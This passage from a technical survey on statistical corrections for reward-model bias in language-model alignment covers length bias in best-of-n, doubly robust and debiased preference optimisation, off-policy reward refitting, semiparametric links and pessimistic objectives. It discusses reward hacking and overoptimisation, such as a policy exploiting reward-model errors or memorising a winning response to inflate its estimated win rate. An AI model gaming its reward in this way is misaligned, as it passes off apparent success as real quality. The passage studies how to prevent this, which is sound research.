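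They applied best-of-64 to a small Llama model. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The correlations in this table are average absolute values over the five reward models:

| | Uncorrected | Curve subtracted | Activation direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length–score correlation across all AlpacaEval responses | 0.316 | 0.037 | Not reported |
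| Correlation within the same prompt, AlpacaEval | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 |
| Correlation within the same prompt, GSM8K | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |
| AlpacaEval win rate against uncorrected selection | – | 48.2–51.2% | 46.2–54.4% |
| Mean GSM8K accuracy | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

Subtracting the curve almost eliminated the overall correlation but slightly increased the correlation among responses to the same prompt, the one that affects best-of-n. This can happen when some prompts get both longer answers and higher scores. If an extra 100 words go with 0.3 more points across all responses but only 0.1 more among answers to the same prompt, subtracting 0.3 penalizes longer answers to that prompt by 0.2 points per 100 words.

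The effects on quality were small and mixed. With the curve, the win rate fell significantly below 50% for two reward models and rose significantly above it for two others. With the activation method, it rose above 50% for four and fell below it for one. The researchers did not tune the curve for each reward model, and the win rate depends somewhat on length despite a built-in adjustment. They also did not measure other spurious features, so they cannot tell whether the losses came from substitution or overcorrection.

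Their survey of 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning found the same gap. In five, the true outcome fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the fall appeared only in this re-test. Twelve others reported improvements under the optimised policy but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the true outcome. None met the strict standard for a certified success, but failing to meet it is not evidence that a method failed. None of the 30 works measured confidence in the optimised policy's responses, although a length penalty is likely to change it.

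## Can the correction be built into training?

Penalising one feature can push the policy towards another, so some researchers correct the training objective instead. They estimate how good a policy is, adjust the estimate with labelled comparisons, and train the policy to maximise the adjusted estimate. Their methods differ mainly in which error they try to correct.

### Doubly robust preference optimisation

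Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, replace the average reward with a win rate, the chance that a person prefers the new policy's response to the reference policy's. If $g(x, y, y')$ is the chance that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$, the win rate is

$$P(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[g(x, y, y')\big].$$

This definition doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model. It makes sense even if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

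Each labelled comparison contains two reference responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a label $Z$ that is 1 if the person chose $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. With a fitted preference model $\hat g$, the estimated win rate is the average over comparisons of

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(x,y,y_a)\big] + \frac{1}{2}(w_1 - w_2)\big(Z - \hat g(x,y_1,y_2)\big), \qquad w_a = \frac{\pi(y_a \mid x)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_a \mid x)}.$$

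The first part is the preference model's prediction for the new policy, and the rest is a weighted residual. Suppose the model gave $y_1$ a 60% chance of being chosen, and the person chose it. If the new policy is three times as likely as the old one to write $y_1$ and half as likely to write $y_2$, the comparison adds $0.5 \times (3 - 0.5) \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.5$.

As in doubly robust evaluation, the bias depends on the product of two errors, here in the preference model and in the reference probabilities. Xu and colleagues maximise the estimate minus a KL penalty. They prove that the trained policy's win rate falls short of the best available one by at most the order of

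$$\beta + \sqrt{\frac{v}{n}} + \frac{v}{n} + \Big\|\frac{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - 1\Big\|\,\|\hat g - g\|,$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $v$ measures how flexible the class of policies is. Their corresponding bound for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, contains the whole error of the reward model. The bound for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, contains the whole error in the reference probabilities. These are upper limits, so they don't prove that one method beats another.

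Xu and colleagues tested the estimator on a policy that writes positive film reviews and has a true win rate of 0.681. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference policy with the wrong language model, or both. The estimator's error became small as comparisons accumulated if at least one component was correct, but it stayed large and barely improved beyond 800 comparisons when both were wrong.

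They then trained policies to summarise Reddit posts. With GPT-4o as the judge, the doubly robust policy beat seven variants of DPO, with win rates from 57.5% to 98.5%. In dialogue, the version with a Bradley-Terry preference model won 57% of comparisons against PPO and roughly tied with DPO. A version with a more general preference model did best.

Developers usually know the reference probabilities, because they generated the responses themselves. But the assumption that the weights stay below a fixed limit is unrealistic for long text. The implementation clips large weights, so the estimate may be biased even when the reference policy is known.

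*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea without weights. Its variance-reduced method keeps an ordinary reward model but trains a more flexible preference model alongside it. The method subtracts the loss that the flexible model predicts on the labelled comparisons, then adds back its average predicted loss over new, unlabelled pairs from the reference policy. If the reference policy is correct, these two terms cancel on average, so they reduce noise without changing what the reward model learns in the long run.

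The correction helps when the simple reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly. If it can, the correction makes no difference in large samples. On a dialogue dataset, the trained policy's responses won 53% to 98% of comparisons against nine baselines. But every response in the loss comes from the reference policy, so the target is still the reward model that best fits those responses, not the responses the trained policy will write.

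### Correcting cheap AI labels

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, the systematic biases of the AI judges that developers increasingly use to label comparisons. Its method combines many AI labels with a small human-labelled set.

Their debiased version of DPO applies prediction-powered inference to the training loss. Let $\ell(\hat Z)$ be the loss on a comparison with the AI label and $\ell(Z)$ the loss with the human label. The corrected loss is

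$$L_{\text{AI}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big[\ell_i(\hat Z_i) - \ell_i(Z_i)\big].$$

The weight $w_i$ adjusts for the two sets of responses coming from different models. It stays fixed during training because neither model is the one being trained.

In DPO, let $u$ be the margin, on the scale of the loss, by which the policy favours the first response. If the judge chose the first response and the person chose the second, the correction adds $wu/n$ to the loss, so training pushes $u$ down. This term has no lower limit, unlike the ordinary DPO loss, which cannot fall below zero. A flexible enough policy could keep reducing the corrected loss forever by making $u$ more negative on that one pair. The theory avoids this by assuming bounded rewards.

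The theory also shows how a better judge reduces the number of human labels needed. Under its stronger conditions, the error from the human-labelled set scales with $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels and $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge disagrees with people. Reducing disagreement from 40% to 10% would therefore cut the number of labels needed for the same error to a quarter. However, the bound also contains $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the smallest probability that the reference policy gives any response, so it is too large to be informative for long text.

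Xia and colleagues also debias identity preference optimisation (IPO), which maximises a win rate like the one above. At each training step, their method, DIPO, generates new responses from the current policy and has the AI judge compare them with reference responses. It then subtracts an estimate of the judge's bias, which it obtains by reweighting the same set of human-labelled comparisons each time.

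In the summarisation experiment, the researchers biased a small judge towards long summaries until it agreed with only 63.1% of the target labels. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled a fifth of the data in place of human annotators. The table shows how often two judges preferred the trained policy's summaries to those in the dataset.

| Method | Haiku as judge | GPT-6 Luna as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, mixed labels | 71.8% | 71.9% |
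| Debiased DPO | 74.6% | 74.1% |
| DPO, target labels only | 81.6% | 77.2% |
| IPO, mixed labels | 65.6% | 67.7% |
| DIPO | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| DIPO with an extra human-label term | 75.8% | 72.2% |
| IPO, target labels only | 78.3% | 77.2% |

The margins of error are a little over one point and don't account for variation between training runs. Debiased DPO closed about 29% of the gap to training on target labels alone as judged by Haiku, and 41% as judged by GPT-6 Luna. DIPO helped as judged by Haiku, which had supplied the target labels, but not as judged by GPT-6 Luna.

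The version with an extra term adds a second estimate of the win rate, based only on human labels. Xia and colleagues point out that this has the same effect on the ideal objective as halving the KL penalty, so the improvement may come partly from letting the policy move further from the reference policy.

DIPO's correction was also small by design. The researchers clipped its weights to between 0.8 and 1.25, so $w_1 - w_2$ could not exceed 0.45. If the judge disagrees with 37% of the labels, the correction can change the estimated win rate by at most $0.5 \times 0.45 \times 0.37$, or about 8 percentage points. Widening the range to 0.7–1.43 made the results slightly worse.

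### Reweighting old comparisons

A reward model that cannot represent people's preferences exactly has to compromise, and the best compromise depends on which responses it has to score. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore refit the reward model as the policy changes. They reuse the old comparisons and give each one the weight

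$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The weighted loss has the same expectation as the loss on new comparisons from the current policy. The old labels remain valid because a person's choice between two given texts doesn't depend on which policy wrote them.

Refitting the reward model after every update would take too many resources, so training proceeds in stages of 100,000 generated responses. Each stage starts by refitting the reward model and uses a KL penalty that measures distance from the previous stage's policy instead of the original one.

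The earlier length example shows why both changes matter. The true outcome is $L - (L^2-1)/4$, and the reward model is a straight line. When answers average length $m$, the best line has slope $1 - m/2$. With a penalty of $\beta = 1$, each stage changes the average length by the slope of the line in use.

| Stage | Average length, original line | True outcome | Average length, refitted line | True outcome |
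|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.00 | 1.88 | 1.00 |

Moving the KL reference without refitting works well for two stages and then overshoots. With refitting, the policy approaches the ideal length of 2 and stays there, but the old comparisons become less useful at each stage. Each weight is a product over two responses, so the effective share of the comparisons is $e^{-2m^2}$. That is 14% for the refit before stage 2, 1.1% before stage 3 and 0.2% before stage 4.

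Real language models would make the weights far more uneven. Ackermann and colleagues limited each weight to 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001, so no pair could have a weight above 1.0023. A pair that had become $10^{20}$ times less likely still kept over 95% of its weight. Their proof that the weighted reward model converges to the best one for the current policy does not cover weights flattened this much. They also say that even exact weights would not guarantee the best policy.

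The method still worked well in experiments with a gold reward model. On summarisation, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate against the dataset's summaries rose from 62.9% with PPO to 73.6% with three stages, averaged over three seeds. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it rose from 80.5% to 89.6%. On chatbot instructions, the same Qwen model's win rate rose less, from 66.1% to 69.5%.

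The source of the gain is less clear. In a test with one seed, PPO reached 59.6%, PPO with only the new KL reference reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Changing the KL reference accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. The remaining 4.2 points are not much larger than the standard deviation between PPO seeds, which was 2.7 points.

The researchers did not test refitting with equal weights. A newly fitted reward model might help simply because its random errors differ from those the policy has already exploited.

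### Dropping the assumed link between rewards and choices

The Bradley-Terry model assumes a particular curve, or *link*, relating the difference in reward to the probability of each choice. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) allows any non-decreasing curve.

The wrong curve can badly distort the fitted rewards. In one of Kallus's simulations, a reward lead of 1 gives a 56% chance of winning and a lead of 2 gives 94%. Under Bradley-Terry, these percentages correspond to leads of 0.24 and 2.76. The larger lead would appear to be more than eleven times the smaller one instead of twice, and training would overvalue responses with large leads.

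The method starts from the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective. For the optimal policy, the difference in reward between two responses is proportional to

$$t_\pi = \log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_0 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0 \mid x)},$$

because the prompt's constant cancels. The chance that a person chooses $y_1$ is therefore $\Psi(t_\pi)$ for some unknown curve $\Psi$. Econometricians call this a single-index model, since the choice depends on the responses only through one number. Kallus develops three ways to find the policy:

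- **Profiling** fits the best non-decreasing curve for each candidate policy, as isotonic calibration does, and chooses the policy whose curve best predicts the choices.
- **Orthogonalising** estimates the curve by averaging choices with similar values of $t_\pi$. Small errors in this curve have only a second-order effect on the policy, as in debiased machine learning.
- **Ranking** looks for a policy whose $t_\pi$ tends to be higher when people chose $y_1$ than when they chose $y_0$. It doesn't estimate the curve at all.

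None of these determines the scale of $t_\pi$, since stretching $t_\pi$ and compressing the curve to match gives the same predictions. Kallus sets the scale by adjusting the finished policy to a chosen KL divergence, which requires prompts but no labels.

In the simulations, each policy chose among 10 responses and learned from 1,000 comparisons. All the methods did well when the true curve was logistic. As the curve moved away from that shape, DPO got worse, while the orthogonalised method remained the best. An experiment with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 5,000 prompts showed a similar pattern, but Kallus ran it only four times and advises reading the results qualitatively.

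The theory assumes that the class of policies contains the optimal one and that a single curve applies to every comparison. It also treats the rewards behind people's choices as the true rewards. If annotators consistently prefer padded answers, the method will learn that preference accurately and reproduce it.

### Why the winning policy's score is still too high

An estimate $\hat P(\pi)$ can be unbiased for every policy fixed in advance and still be too high for the policy that maximises it. This is the optimiser's curse again, applied to policies instead of responses.

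Suppose 100 policies all have a true win rate of 0.60, and each policy's estimated win rate is unbiased, with an independent normal error of standard deviation 0.02. The highest of the 100 estimates will be 0.65 on average. Similar policies have correlated errors, which makes this overestimate smaller, but training searches far more than 100 policies.

Importance weights can make the problem much worse. Suppose a labelled response of 100 tokens won its comparison, and the reference policy gave each token a probability of 37%, so the whole response had a probability of about $e^{-100}$. If a new policy writes that response 1% of the time, its importance weight is about $10^{41}$. With 1,000 comparisons and a residual of 0.4, the doubly robust estimate of the win rate would exceed $10^{37}$, though no win rate can exceed 1. The KL divergence of the new policy from the reference on that prompt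 would be less than one nat.

The same formula is right on average for any policy chosen without looking at the labels. It fails here because the policy has memorised a winning response. Clipping prevents such extremes but adds some bias.

Generating new responses at each step removes only part of the inflation. The bound that Xia and colleagues prove for DIPO after $T$ steps includes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2(T+1))}{N}} \quad\text{for the AI judgements and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{v}{n}} \quad\text{for the human labels},$$

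where $N$ is the number of prompts per step. Going from a thousand steps to a million raises the AI term by only 38%, because each step uses new judgements. The human term depends on $v$, the flexibility of the policy class, because every step reuses the same $n$ labels.

DIPO's final score uses one more batch of AI judgements but the same human labels, so it can still be too high. The researchers prove that a version of their estimator is as precise as possible for a fixed policy, but they state that this claim does not extend to policy learning. Their published win rates avoid this inflation because they come from separate test prompts. Developers who train against a debiased objective still need the fresh-label protocol to report a result.

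### Lower confidence bounds and ensembles

A *pessimistic* objective maximises a lower confidence bound instead of the estimate itself:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \big\{\hat P(\pi) - c(\pi)\big\},$$

where $c(\pi)$ is large enough that, with high probability, $|\hat P(\pi) - P(\pi)| \le c(\pi)$ for every policy at once. Selection then does no harm, because the bound for the chosen policy holds along with all the others. The chosen policy is also at least as good as any other policy $\pi$, up to a loss of $2c(\pi)$. It can therefore do much worse only than policies about which the data say little.

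With 100 policies and standard errors of 0.02, a simultaneous 95% lower bound subtracts about 0.066 from each estimate. The selected policy's estimate averages 0.65, but its lower bound averages 0.584, slightly below the true value of 0.60. Selecting by lower bound can also change which policy is chosen. If one policy has an estimate of 0.66 with a standard error of 0.04 and another has 0.64 with a standard error of 0.01, their lower bounds are 0.53 and 0.61, so the second is chosen.

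A valid $c(\pi)$ is hard to find. A standard error accounts for sampling noise but not for bias that can't be detected from the labels. A bound that holds for every policy a neural network can represent may be too wide to use.

One practical substitute is a stronger penalty on distance from the reference policy, such as the chi-squared divergence, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^2] - 1$, which is the variance of the importance weights. For the policy that memorised a response, this divergence is about $10^{39}$, although the KL divergence is below 1. Huang et al. (2024), cited by Kallus, use the chi-squared divergence to prevent overoptimisation.

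Another substitute is an *ensemble*, a group of reward models. Developers can use the group's average score, its lowest score, or its average minus a penalty for disagreement. Ackermann and colleagues cite three studies in which ensembles improved training. In one of them, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it.

Averaging reward models reduces label noise but not the error they share. In the earlier example, the noise had a variance of 0.10 and the shared error 0.15, which gave a distortion of 0.5 at $\beta = 0.5$. Averaging five models, each fitted on its own equally large set of labels, cuts the noise variance to 0.02 and the distortion to $(0.15 + 0.02)/0.5 = 0.34$. Even an unlimited number of models would leave a distortion of 0.30 from the shared error, and penalizing disagreement between the models would not reduce it.

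### Which error matters most?

| Method | Error it corrects | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust | A wrong preference model or wrong reference probabilities | Moderate importance weights |
| Variance-reduced | Extra noise when the reward model is too simple | A reward model that also fits the new policy's responses |
| Debiased AI labels | Bias in the AI judge | Accurate human labels |
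| Off-policy correction | A reward model fitted to outdated responses | Old responses that resemble the new ones |
| Semiparametric | The wrong curve from rewards to choices | A policy class that contains the best policy |

The sharpest disagreement is over whether the change in the policy's responses is itself a problem. Ackermann and colleagues argue that standard training may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons, because a reward model fitted to the reference policy's responses is the wrong one once the policy's responses have changed. Kallus sees no problem with coverage as long as the comparisons come from the same reference policy that the KL constraint uses.

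These views differ because Ackermann and colleagues assume that the reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly, while Kallus assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy, so enough data from the reference policy can identify it. In the length example, Ackermann and colleagues are right if the reward model is a straight line, but a model that includes $L^2$ would learn the true outcome from reference responses alone. With limited data, though, even that model could be inaccurate at lengths the reference policy rarely produces.

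Xia and colleagues focus on the labels instead. If the AI judge is biased, reweighting its comparisons or changing the link function will only reproduce its preferences more faithfully. Human labels can correct that bias, though not the annotators' own mistakes.

The experiments don't settle the matter, because the main ones compare each method with standard training rather than with the other methods, and models rather than people judged the doubly robust, debiased, off-policy and semiparametric policies. A developer can learn more by collecting new human comparisons between the trained policy's own responses. If the AI judge disagrees with people equally often on old and new responses, the problem is more likely to be the labels. If the reward model predicts people's choices well on old responses but poorly on new ones, the problem is more likely to be the change in the policy's responses.
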